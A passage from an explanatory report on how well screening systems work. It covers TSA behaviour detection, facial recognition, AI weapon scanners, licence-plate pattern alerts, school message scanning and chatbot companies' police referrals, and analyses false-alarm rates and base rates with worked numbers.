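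GAO and the department also disagreed about the signs. The validation study examined 41 of them in 247,630 past referrals and reported that 14 were associated with at least one high-risk outcome. GAO reanalyzed the full data and found 18 such signs. It also found 20 signs that were associated with a lower chance of at least one high-risk outcome. A few signs were in both groups. The department called GAO's analysis misleading.

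The department's objection had merit, though perhaps for a different reason than the one it gave. All 247,630 passengers had already been referred, usually because they had enough points. A passenger who showed one sign therefore needed fewer others to be referred. In such a group, a weak sign can look like evidence of innocence because the people without it had stronger signs. The data can't show how any of the signs would perform among ordinary passengers, which undermines the study's 14 positive results as much as its 20 negative ones. The auditors considered the records too unreliable for this kind of analysis and used them only to check the study's work.

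### The 2017 audit and the end of SPOT

In March 2015, Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported its evidence for behavior detection. TSA cut its checklist from 94 signs to 36 and hired a contractor to look for research that supported them. In 2017, TSA gave the auditors 178 sources.

GAO accepted only three of the 178 sources that TSA cited as evidence for its 36 behavioral signs. Of the rest, 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites, and 21 discussed other people's research without presenting any of their own. Another 17 were original studies, but five of these did not meet accepted research standards and 12 were not relevant to the signs TSA cited them for. The three accepted sources supported eight signs, seven of which had only one source each. TSA had no valid evidence for the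 other 28 signs.

A lack of research does not prove that the 28 signs are useless. But TSA had by then run the program for a decade, and it had chosen these sources itself to support its case.

TSA had already cut the program from about 3,100 full-time officers to 2,600 after the 2013 audit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog*, which also reports that the American Civil Liberties Union warned of racial and religious profiling. In fiscal year 2017, TSA ended behavior detection as a separate program and began moving about 2,660 people and $196 million into ordinary checkpoint screening. It later abolished the job of behavior detection officer. TSA officials told GAO that the audit's recommendation was one of several reasons for the cuts. The auditors still advised TSA to limit spending on any behavior detection that remained.

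### Quiet Skies

In July 2018, the Boston Globe revealed a TSA program called Quiet Skies, in which federal air marshals secretly observed selected travelers on their flights. TSA wrote rules based on intelligence about how terrorists travel, and software applied them to travelers' bookings and past trips. People could match a rule without being on a terrorist watchlist or under investigation. Those who matched faced extra screening for a limited period, and marshals might board their flights.

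The marshals then worked from a checklist much like SPOT's, noting whether the traveler fidgeted, sweated heavily, slept or went to the lavatory. Quiet Skies screened travelers first by travel history and then by behavior. This design was better than SPOT's in one respect, because its two screens used different evidence. But the second screen relied on the same weak signs as SPOT, and the first depended on patterns from a small number of past plots.

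According to the Globe, TSA officials told congressional staff in August 2018 that marshals had monitored about 5,000 Americans in recent months and that none had merited further scrutiny. The department's inspector general reported in 2020 that TSA had not set up measures to show whether the program worked.

On June 5, 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended Quiet Skies. Her department said the program cost about $200 million a year and had never stopped a terrorist attack. The department also accused the Biden administration of using the program against political opponents and to benefit its allies.

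The accusation concerned two cases in particular. Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic congresswoman who later became President Trump's director of national intelligence, came under Quiet Skies surveillance in 2024 and called it retaliation for her criticism of Vice President Kamala Harris. TSA said at the time that matching one of its rules did not imply anything bad about a traveler. The other case was the husband of Democratic senator Jeanne Shaheen. TSA exempted him from the program after she contacted the agency. Her office said she had complained about repeated airport searches and had not known that he was on a Quiet Skies list.

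Both cases show that when rules are secret, people who are flagged can't tell whether they matched a pattern or an official singled them out, and people with connections have a better chance of getting off the list. Tables of false alarms leave out these harms. The cases don't show how well the program detected terrorists.

### Why "no attack stopped" proves little

Critics of SPOT and Quiet Skies have often pointed out that neither program is known to have stopped an attack. Because attackers are so rare, this is much weaker evidence against the programs than it would be if they encountered attackers every week.

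If three terrorists tried to board American flights while a program was running, a screen that catches half of all terrorists would have a 12.5 percent chance of missing all three. A screen that catches one in ten would have a 73 percent chance. A record of no catches is therefore evidence against a claim that the screen catches most terrorists, but it barely helps to distinguish a weak screen from a useless one. If no terrorists tried to fly, the record provides no evidence of how well the screen detects them.

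Air marshals watched 5,000 travelers without result, which is similarly uninformative. If one traveler in 10 million is a terrorist, rules that made the selected travelers a thousand times more likely to be terrorists would still produce a list on which only one person in 10,000 was a terrorist. Marshals who watched 5,000 people from that list would probably find no terrorists.

Like would-be spies put off by the polygraph, deterred attackers leave no record, so an agency can't take credit for every year without an attack. In September 2017, GAO reported that TSA had no information on how well any of its passenger security measures deterred attacks. These measures included the air marshals, who cost about $800 million in fiscal year 2015 and whose main purpose, according to officials, included deterrence.

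An agency should still measure what it can. It can count the people it flags, record what happened to them and compare them with a random group checked equally thoroughly. It can also send testers with something to hide through screening. TSA proposed this in its 2012 plan, using actors under realistic stress, but had no such results for SPOT at the time. The later experiment with mock passengers shows that such a test is possible at working airports.

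## Field records of AI systems that scan schools, streets and roads

Many AI systems log their scans and alerts automatically, so police forces and schools can publish the kind of counts that the TSA struggled to collect for behavior detection. The best records come from systems that look for a known face or a weapon, because someone can check the person's identity or open the bag within minutes. Records are much poorer for systems that infer suspicion from a driver's route or a pupil's writing.

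### Live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with photographs on a watchlist. When a face is similar enough to a photograph, the software alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person. According to the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, some police systems use a similarity threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that setting, London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct. The correct alerts led to 962 arrests.

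The cameras scanned more than 3 million faces over the year. About one face in 1,450 set off an alert, and about one in 300,000 set off a false one. Even if the system recognized only half of the wanted people who passed, its likelihood ratio would be about 150,000, compared with 5 or 51 for the polygraph in the National Research Council's example of 10,000 employees. Nearly all of the alerts can be correct because this ratio is so high and because people on a police watchlist are far more common on a London street than attackers are.

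The Metropolitan Police regards these results as proof that the technology works. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). A later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, reports more than 2,100 arrests since the force began using the system.

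In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on structures such as lampposts instead of vans. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports one false alert.

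A correct alert means only that the person is on a watchlist. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists 114,484 faces scanned and 55 alerts on five days in the city center in December 2025 and January 2026. Officers confirmed 52 of the alerts as correct. Of these, 14 led to an arrest, 25 to some other outcome and 13 to no action. The register also counts the other three as true but marks them "unconfirmed".

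Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends partly on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5 percent of the time if half of them were Black, and about once in 2,400 times if a quarter were.

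### Rates per scan and rates per alert

Western Australia Police finished a five-month trial of live facial recognition on October 31, 2026. The system scanned 1,380,882 faces, produced nine incorrect alerts and led to 122 arrests, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which summarizes a report in the Guardian. The police gave the error rate as 0.00065 percent. But the system raised only 292 alerts, so 3.08 percent of them were wrong, according to Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026).

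Both figures are based on the same nine false alerts. The 0.00065 percent is the share of scans that produced a false alert, which is the rate a resident needs when deciding whether to walk past the camera. It almost exactly equals the false positive rate, because hardly anyone who walks past is on the watchlist. An officer about to stop someone needs the 3.08 percent, which is the share of alerts that were false (100 percent minus the precision).

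The two rates can give opposite impressions of the same system. The British Transport Police tested facial recognition at London railway stations. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that opposes the technology, reports the results up to June 2026 in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

| Police force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per scan | Share of alerts that were false |
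|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 1 in 300,000 | 0.5% |
| Western Australia Police, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | 3% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

The railway system produced slightly fewer false alerts per scan than the Met's, but its only alert was false. With just one false alert, its true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Chance does not explain the lack of correct alerts, because at the Met's rate 330,000 faces would have produced about 230 of them. Hardly anyone on the watchlist may have used those stations while the cameras were on, or the system may have failed to recognize them, but the counts can't show which. By September the force had scanned more than 500,000 faces and spent £320,000 without making any arrests directly from the system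 (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

Sussex Police reported that all 61 of its alerts from 180,000 faces were correct (Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*). With only 61 alerts, the rule of three implies that up to about 5 percent could be wrong in the long run, so Sussex's system may be no more precise than Western Australia's.

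Western Australia's police commissioner, Col Blanch, said none of the nine false alerts led to an arrest or a complaint, though each led to an interaction. Civil Liberties Australia disputes the error rate police reported and also objects that officers scanned people "with no reasonable suspicion whatsoever". That objection would apply even if the system made no mistakes. Correct alerts can also flag people who are doing nothing wrong at the time. The Australian trial led police to engage with 146 registered sex offenders, more people than they arrested.

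### Weapon scanners at entrances

Scanners made by the American company Evolv use electromagnetic sensors and AI to look for weapons on people walking through an entrance. When a scanner raises an alarm, a tablet shows staff where to search for the suspected weapon. An alarm is quick to check, like an airport X-ray alert, but pupils and hospital visitors carry many harmless objects that resemble weapons to a scanner.

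Three sites have released enough data to compare the number of alarms with the number of people scanned. The hospital figures below come from Hell Gate's *NYC Has Tried AI Weapons Scanners Before* (2024), the subway figures from ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, and the school figures from CBS News' *Philadelphia-area school district leader reflects on new AI safety system* (2025).

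| Site | Entries scanned | Alarms | Weapons found | Alarms per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobi Medical Center in the Bronx, seven months in 2022 | 194,000 | about 51,000 | 295, including 24 guns | 173 |
| New York subway, 30 days in 2024 | 2,749 | 130 | 12 knives | 11 |
| Three schools in Upper Darby, Pennsylvania, 2024–25 | almost 800,000 | 70,000 | 16, no guns | about 4,400 |

The hospital's count of 295 weapons excludes 7,027 alarms set off by law enforcement officers, who were presumably carrying their service weapons. The scanner's precision was about 14 percent if those alarms count as correct, and about 0.6 percent if the hospital wanted to find only people who should not have been armed. The scanner worked equally well under both definitions, but the alarms for officers were not useful to the hospital.

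The subway pilot had the fewest alarms per weapon, partly because the scanners flagged only about 5 percent of riders, compared with 26 percent of hospital visitors. The base rate of detectable weapons probably mattered too, since the scanners found one knife for every 229 riders but only one weapon for every 50,000 school entries. Police would not say whether the 12 knives were illegal or were tools riders are allowed to carry. The pilot was far too small to show how well the scanners detect guns, because riders may not have carried any.

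The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a privacy group, and IPVM, which researches security equipment, studied Evolv scanners at museums, a stadium and other New York venues. According to S.T.O.P.'s *Stand By Me*, the scanners falsely flagged one visitor in four, and up to 54 percent of visitors on rainy days. Operators often ignored the alarms or made only a cursory check, so a gun could get in even if the scanner detected it. The claim that no visitor was carrying a weapon also needs some caution, because cursory checks could easily have missed one.

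#### Catching more weapons means more false alarms

In October 2022, someone stabbed a student with a seven-inch knife that Evolv's scanners had reportedly missed, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US laws against deceptive advertising. School officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. At that rate, a school would search half of its unarmed pupils each morning. Even if the scanner never missed a weapon, an alarm would only double the odds that a pupil was carrying one (a likelihood ratio of 2).

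The agency accused Evolv of falsely claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons. The company settled in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop making unsupported claims. It also had to let some school districts cancel their contracts. Only five of the 65 districts offered this option took it, according to *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026). This suggests that most of the districts still found the scanners useful, or at least did not want to replace them.

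Evolv had earlier promoted a test by an outside laboratory as "fully independent". IPVM found that Evolv paid for the test and that its executives helped choose the scoring criteria and edited 14 drafts of the report. One finding removed from the report was that the scanner detected only 53 percent of knives, according to Louisville Public Media (2023). The unredacted report also showed that the scanner detected 92 percent of micro-compact pistols, whereas IPVM says an ordinary metal detector would alert on nearly all of them.

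Evolv executive Anil Chitkara defended the omissions by saying that attackers could exploit any published weakness and that the company shares such gaps confidentially with buyers. The concern about attackers is reasonable for details such as which knife to carry and where to hide it, but it is a weaker reason for leaving parents with the impression that the scanner catches nearly everything.

#### What the schools found

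Scanners have found weapons in schools. In March 2026, police in Nashville arrested a 17-year-old after an AI detector identified a loaded handgun in his backpack, Blad reports. Schools in Louisville, Kentucky, found 19 items in the 2024–25 school year, including guns at two high schools and 11 knives, according to WDRB (2025). The district said it had found drastically fewer guns in its schools since installing the scanners. It has released no matching count of scans or alarms, so nobody can work out how many searches it took to find each weapon.

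School officials often cite a scanner's "clearance rate", the share of pupils who walk through without setting off an alarm. In Prince William County, Virginia, the rate is 92 percent, and the district's security director put the national average in the mid-80s (WTOP's *Prince William schools officials* (2024)). In Upper Darby, it was about 91 percent. The rate does not show how accurate a scanner is, because a scanner that never sounded an alarm would have a rate of 100 percent.

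The same pupils walk through the scanners every school day, often carrying the same laptop, so the same people repeatedly set off false alarms. Most of Upper Darby's 70,000 alerts were for umbrellas, computers and eyeglass cases. If each check took 20 seconds, staff spent nearly 400 hours checking all the alerts. In Charlotte, North Carolina, officials tell pupils to hold their Chromebooks above their heads as they walk through, which makes it easier to see what set off the scanner.

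In Upper Darby, almost 800,000 entries produced 70,000 alerts and 16 forbidden items, but no identified attackers. The items were seven knives or box cutters, seven pepper sprays and two sets of brass knuckles. Police checked the families' backgrounds and in some cases carried out a threat assessment, but the district did not consider any of the pupils a threat.

### Cameras that look for guns

Other companies, such as ZeroEyes and Omnilert, analyze video from security cameras for visible guns. The system that mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun works this way. There is much less public evidence on these products than on walk-through scanners. According to Blad, no federal agency tracks how schools use AI weapon detection, so there is no national count of alerts to compare with guns found.

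The denominator is especially important for cameras because a vendor can count errors per image, per camera or per day. Suppose a school has 100 cameras and the software checks one image a second from each of them for eight hours, or 2.88 million images a day. A false positive rate of one in a million images would still produce about three false alerts every school day, or more than 500 a year. The images are not independent, so a single broom handle might set off a run of false alerts. Human reviewers can dismiss many of these alerts before anyone calls the police, but only if the image is clear enough to show what the object is.

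These cameras also can't see a gun inside a bag. An attacker may take the gun out only seconds before shooting, which leaves little time for an alert to help. A vendor's test on clear images of people holding guns would not measure either of these problems.

### Vehicles flagged by their routes

License plate readers can check passing cars against a list, much as facial recognition checks faces. The US Border Patrol also uses them to decide which drivers seem suspicious. Tau and Burke (2025) described the program in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation based partly on interviews with eight former officials. Cameras record the plates of passing cars, and an algorithm looks for unusual trips based on each car's origin, destination and route. Drivers can attract suspicion by making a short visit to the border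 region, taking a backcountry road or using a rental car.

Agents look at the flagged vehicles and may ask local police to stop one. The police then find another reason for the stop, such as speeding or a dangling air freshener, so the driver doesn't learn about the tip. Officers call these "whisper stops".

In 2022, Alek Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, for a business meeting and stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the border. Deputies stopped him at the Border Patrol's request, held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. In February 2025, police stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who was driving packages to Mexico for a small trucking company. They found no contraband but arrested him because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his supervisor said came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him. The company's owner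 estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees.

These cases show how a false flag can harm a driver, but not how common false flags are. Former officials gave Tau and Burke conflicting accounts of the program's success. One agent in California said that the program found contraband 85 percent of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. An official in another sector knew of no successful seizures based solely on license plate patterns. Both accounts may be right if agents combined the patterns with other information, or if the California agent counted only the vehicles he had picked out himself. The deputy who stopped Schott said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", but he may not have meant only stops based on travel patterns.

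If one vehicle in 1,000 on these roads carries contraband, a hit rate of 10 percent would require a likelihood ratio of about 110, which would be impressive for an algorithm that knows only a car's route. A hit rate of 85 percent would require a ratio of about 5,700. The Border Patrol could easily test such claims, because a search usually settles whether a car contains drugs. It would need to publish how many vehicles the algorithm flags, how many of those the police stop, and what the searches find.

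The Border Patrol has published none of these figures, and the total number of people stopped is unknown. Outsiders can't reconstruct the figures from court files, because police reports often hide the agency's role and drivers released without charge may never appear in court records. Former officials said the agency has proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details about its cameras, so some successes may be missing too. Any published hit rate would also need to be compared with the rate for randomly chosen vehicles searched just as thoroughly, to avoid the verification bias that undermined the study of SPOT.

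#### Flock's pattern alerts

Flock runs a national network of license plate readers for police. In February 2025, it announced Multi-State Insights, which alerts police when "suspect vehicles" appear in several states. It also lets police search for cars that often travel together or that appeared at several locations. Flock argues that drug trafficking, human trafficking and organized shoplifting often cross state lines, so these tools can uncover criminal networks that a single police department would miss.

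Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, objected on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that Flock had begun to generate suspicion instead of just helping police investigate it. The risk to innocent drivers depends on what Flock means by "suspect vehicles". An alert that a car has entered another state resembles a watchlist match if police have already linked the car to a crime. But if software picks cars because of their movements, most of those it flags could belong to commuters, truck drivers and people visiting relatives.

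Stanley pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how the algorithm worked, what data Flock had trained it on or how often it made mistakes. Flock's hit rates for these pattern alerts remain unpublished. In 2026 the ACLU has written mostly about other problems. In February it reported that a Kansas town had used license plate readers to target a man who wrote an op-ed, and in April it warned cities about changes to Flock's legal terms. The Kansas case is evidence that police can misuse plate records, but it doesn't show how well the pattern alerts identify criminals.

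### Software that reads pupils' messages

Many American schools use software that scans what pupils write in their school accounts for signs of violence, self-harm, bullying and other problems. One product, Gaggle, sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, according to an Associated Press investigation published in August 2025. School officials decided that almost two-thirds of the alerts did not involve real issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

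Over a third of the alerts concerned something that staff considered real, a far higher share than for the weapon scanners. But the software searched for problems much more common than planned attacks. A message about self-harm may be a very good reason to help a pupil, but it is not evidence that the software can identify a future gunman. Staff also judged which alerts were real by reading the messages and talking to pupils, which is less reliable than checking a bag for a gun.

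The alert count can't show how often the software flags harmless writing without the number of harmless messages and documents it scanned. If it had scanned 10 million harmless items, about 800 false alerts would be one in 12,500. Those 800 would still take up most of the time staff spend on alerts, and each may mean questioning a child about a poem or a joke.

### The threats that nobody flagged

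All of these records start with an alert, so they don't identify the threats a system missed. If a camera fails to recognize a wanted man, the log includes him among the faces that didn't match. The missed knife became known only because someone used it in a stabbing. In Dallas in April 2024, a student walked through metal detectors at his school's entrance and later shot a classmate in the thigh. School police blamed human error.

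A falling number of weapons is just as hard to interpret. In Prince William County, the number of weapons other than guns fell by 72 percent in the 2023–24 school year, and a school board member saw this as a sign that the scanners were a good investment. The scanners may have persuaded pupils to leave knives at home. But pupils may also have found other ways to bring them in, and the number could have fallen even without the scanners.

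Searching random people whom the scanner did not flag would help only to a limited extent. In Upper Darby, about 730,000 entries set off no alert. If staff had searched 1,000 of these at random and found nothing, the upper limit from the rule of three would still be nearly 2,200 missed weapons.

Planted tests are more efficient. Police can put volunteers' photographs on a watchlist and count how many the cameras recognize, and a school can send trained staff through its scanner with disabled guns. If the scanner caught the gun in all of 59 independent attempts, the school could be 95 percent confident that its sensitivity was above 95 percent for those guns carried in those ways. Jacobi hospital could have run a similar test without planting guns, since thousands of armed officers walked through its scanners. If it had also counted the armed officers who set off no alarm, it would have known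 how often the scanners missed their guns.

Planted tests are much less useful for driving patterns and messages. A tester can follow a route that the Border Patrol considers suspicious, but an alert would show only that the algorithm flags that route. The tester would still need to know how often real smugglers, including those nobody has caught, take it.

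## Chatbot companies that report users to the police

People tell chatbots things they would not write in a school essay or say in front of a camera. A user may describe a grudge, a weapon and an intended victim over several weeks, which is better evidence of intent than a driver's route or a passenger's fidgeting. But a chatbot company must screen hundreds of millions of users, and many of those who write about killing are writing fiction, following the news or venting.

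### From a flagged chat to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company looks for dangerous ChatGPT users. Software checks what people write and how they behave, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which recognizes copies of known files. When the software flags a conversation or account, a trained reviewer reads it in context and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, send the case for closer review or conclude that the user broke the rules. For a serious violation, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately, ban the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

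Most cases that lead to a ban end there. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, investigators examine it more closely and rate the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

A reviewer can decide whether to ban a user by reading what the user has already written. Deciding whether to call the police requires predicting whether the user will attack someone, and the conversation may not contain enough information for that.

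OpenAI has lowered its bar for reporting users to the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that in June 2025 reviewers had looked for "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI later consulted mental health, behavioral and police experts and made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat to be reported, so the police receive more names. O'Leary also promised periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated system. Lowering those thresholds would give reviewers more chats to read.

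In October 2026, OpenAI announced responses milder than a police report. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Ending a novelist's chat by mistake does much less harm than reporting the novelist to the police, so OpenAI can accept more false alarms when it uses these milder responses.

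### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before killing herself. The attack killed eight victims and wounded 27 other people, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. She had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated what to do, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in *A few recent stories about technology, high-profile incidents in the news* (2026) by the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), an American police research group. Some urged company leaders to alert Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not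 contact the police.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

OpenAI says the first account did not meet its threshold in June 2025. O'Leary added that the company would report the same account under its newer criteria. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

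Two weeks after the attack, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked on the new criteria "several months ago". The company had therefore probably begun loosening its criteria before the shooting, when it already had a record of the banned account. Reviewing old bans under the new criteria might have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar in time, but O'Leary did not mention any such review.

#### What the lawsuits allege

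Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people who were present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints on September 2. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The September plaintiffs also allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the investigators.

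Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and lawyers who handle such cases report to him, and he denied that public relations played any part.

British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on September 21. The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). It wants damages for costs such as mental health care and a replacement school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province says that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*,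 2026). Before the filing, lawyer Kyla Lee wrote in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that the province's legal theory was new and that the case faced real obstacles.

#### What the police already knew

According to the Journal reporting that PERF quotes, police had visited Van Rootselaar's home many times over mental health concerns and had apprehended her more than once for assessment. They once took guns from the house but returned them after a resident petitioned for them. PERF's director thought OpenAI clearly should have called the police, but conceded that a call might not have made a difference.

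This history weakens the claim that one call would have prevented the attack, since the police had already intervened several times without lasting effect. But it also makes the failure to call look worse. The same chats point to a much higher risk of violence when they come from someone with a history of crises and guns in the house than from a random user, because the odds of violence are higher to begin with. A report would have let the police read the chats alongside their own files, which OpenAI could not see.

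#### What remains unproven

The chats are not public, so outsiders can't judge how specific they were. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI refused to share them even with the province (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). It is also unproven who made the final decision, why they made it, and what the police could lawfully have done with a report in June 2025.

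OpenAI and the plaintiffs may disagree less about the risk than it seems. Investigators could have found the threat credible while whoever made the decision judged that it wasn't imminent, and the attack did come eight months later. On that reading, the main fault was requiring the threat to be imminent, because a person seriously considering an attack months away can already be very dangerous.

Hindsight also makes the choice look easier than it was. The most useful missing numbers are how many other accounts OpenAI banned in 2025 after similar conversations and how many of their owners hurt anyone. If there were only 20 such accounts, reporting them all would have been an easy decision, but if there were 20,000, these chats were much weaker evidence, at least by themselves, than they now appear.

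### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It has 1.2 billion weekly users, so that is about one referral for every 6 million people. The company said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it gave almost no other detail. OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the reports, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

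Even a count of arrests would not establish precision. OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim about disrupted plots. One described a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

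If the man really planned to kill his son, this referral may have saved the child's life. But the chatbot's replies are missing, and a message can look very different if the chatbot was playing a character or helping with a story. The dates also cast doubt on OpenAI's claim. The man was released on August 13 after 54 days, so he went into custody around June 20, and this referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. The other story was about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

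OpenAI left out three figures that outsiders would need to fill in the table of hits and errors:

- how many flagged conversations its staff reviewed
- how many of its referrals turned out to concern a real danger
- how many attackers used ChatGPT without OpenAI referring them

The company could estimate sensitivity more easily than an airport or a school could. After Tumbler Ridge, it searched its records and found the attacker's second account. It could do the same for every attacker police name publicly, then report how many had accounts, how many its software had flagged and how many it had referred. Some attackers would have used false names, so the estimate would be rough, but it would be better than none.

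OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency government requests for data, but no figures on violence. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

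### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported at least two users to the police in the late summer and fall of 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, reconstructs the cases from news stories. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and notified San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told a local news site that he had been joking, and by September 4 the police had not arrested him.

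Six weeks after the first case, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

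Anthropic seems to have had good reason to make both reports, because each user had named a target and claimed to have a gun. That is more specific than anything in a polygraph chart or an airport checklist. But neither case shows that the company can predict attacks. If the threat itself is a crime, reporting it can be legally justified even if the person would never have hurt anyone. The August case took more than three days to reach the police, which is slow if Anthropic believed an attack was imminent.

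Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies state what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, what threshold they use, or what happens to flagged conversations that fall short of it. Brinsa also cites a November 2026 paper by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno that compares what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta publish about violent content. Meta also releases models that people can download and run on their own computers, so conversations with those models may never pass through a company that could report them.

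### A worked example with 800 million users

Consider a hypothetical chatbot with 800 million users, 80 of whom will attack someone in the coming year. Suppose the company's software flags 90 percent of the future attackers and one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag 72 attackers and about 80,000 harmless people, so about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

That false positive rate applies to each user over a whole year, so the rate per message must be much lower. If a typical user sends 1,000 messages a year and the errors are independent, the software can wrongly flag only about one message in 10 million.

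At ten minutes each, reading 80,000 flags would occupy seven or eight full-time reviewers for a year, which is a small team for a large company. Deciding whom to report is the difficult part. If reviewers correctly report 90 percent of the attackers they see, as assumed in the table, they report 65 of the 72.

| Share of harmless flagged users whom reviewers report | Harmless people reported | Share of reports that are right |
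|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,000 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 800 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 45% |

For half of the reports to be right, reviewers could report no more than 65 of the 80,000 harmless people, or about one in 1,200. The two checks are far from independent, because reviewers mostly read the same words that triggered the software and can't search a bedroom or ask a neighbor. Even if reviewers met this standard, 15 of the 80 attackers would go unreported, eight because the software missed them and seven because reviewers dismissed them.

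OpenAI's third-quarter figure, if typical, implies about 800 referrals a year. In the hypothetical, a company that made 800 reports could be right about at most 72, or 9 percent. But OpenAI's referrals cover more than mass attacks, as the Brazilian case shows, and the wider category is less rare. The United Nations estimates roughly 450,000 homicides a year worldwide. If ChatGPT users committed a tenth of these, all 800 referrals could be correct and OpenAI would still have reported fewer than 2 percent of the killings in advance. Depending on what the company counts as a threat, 800 reports a year may be far too many or far too few.

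### How professionals assess a threat

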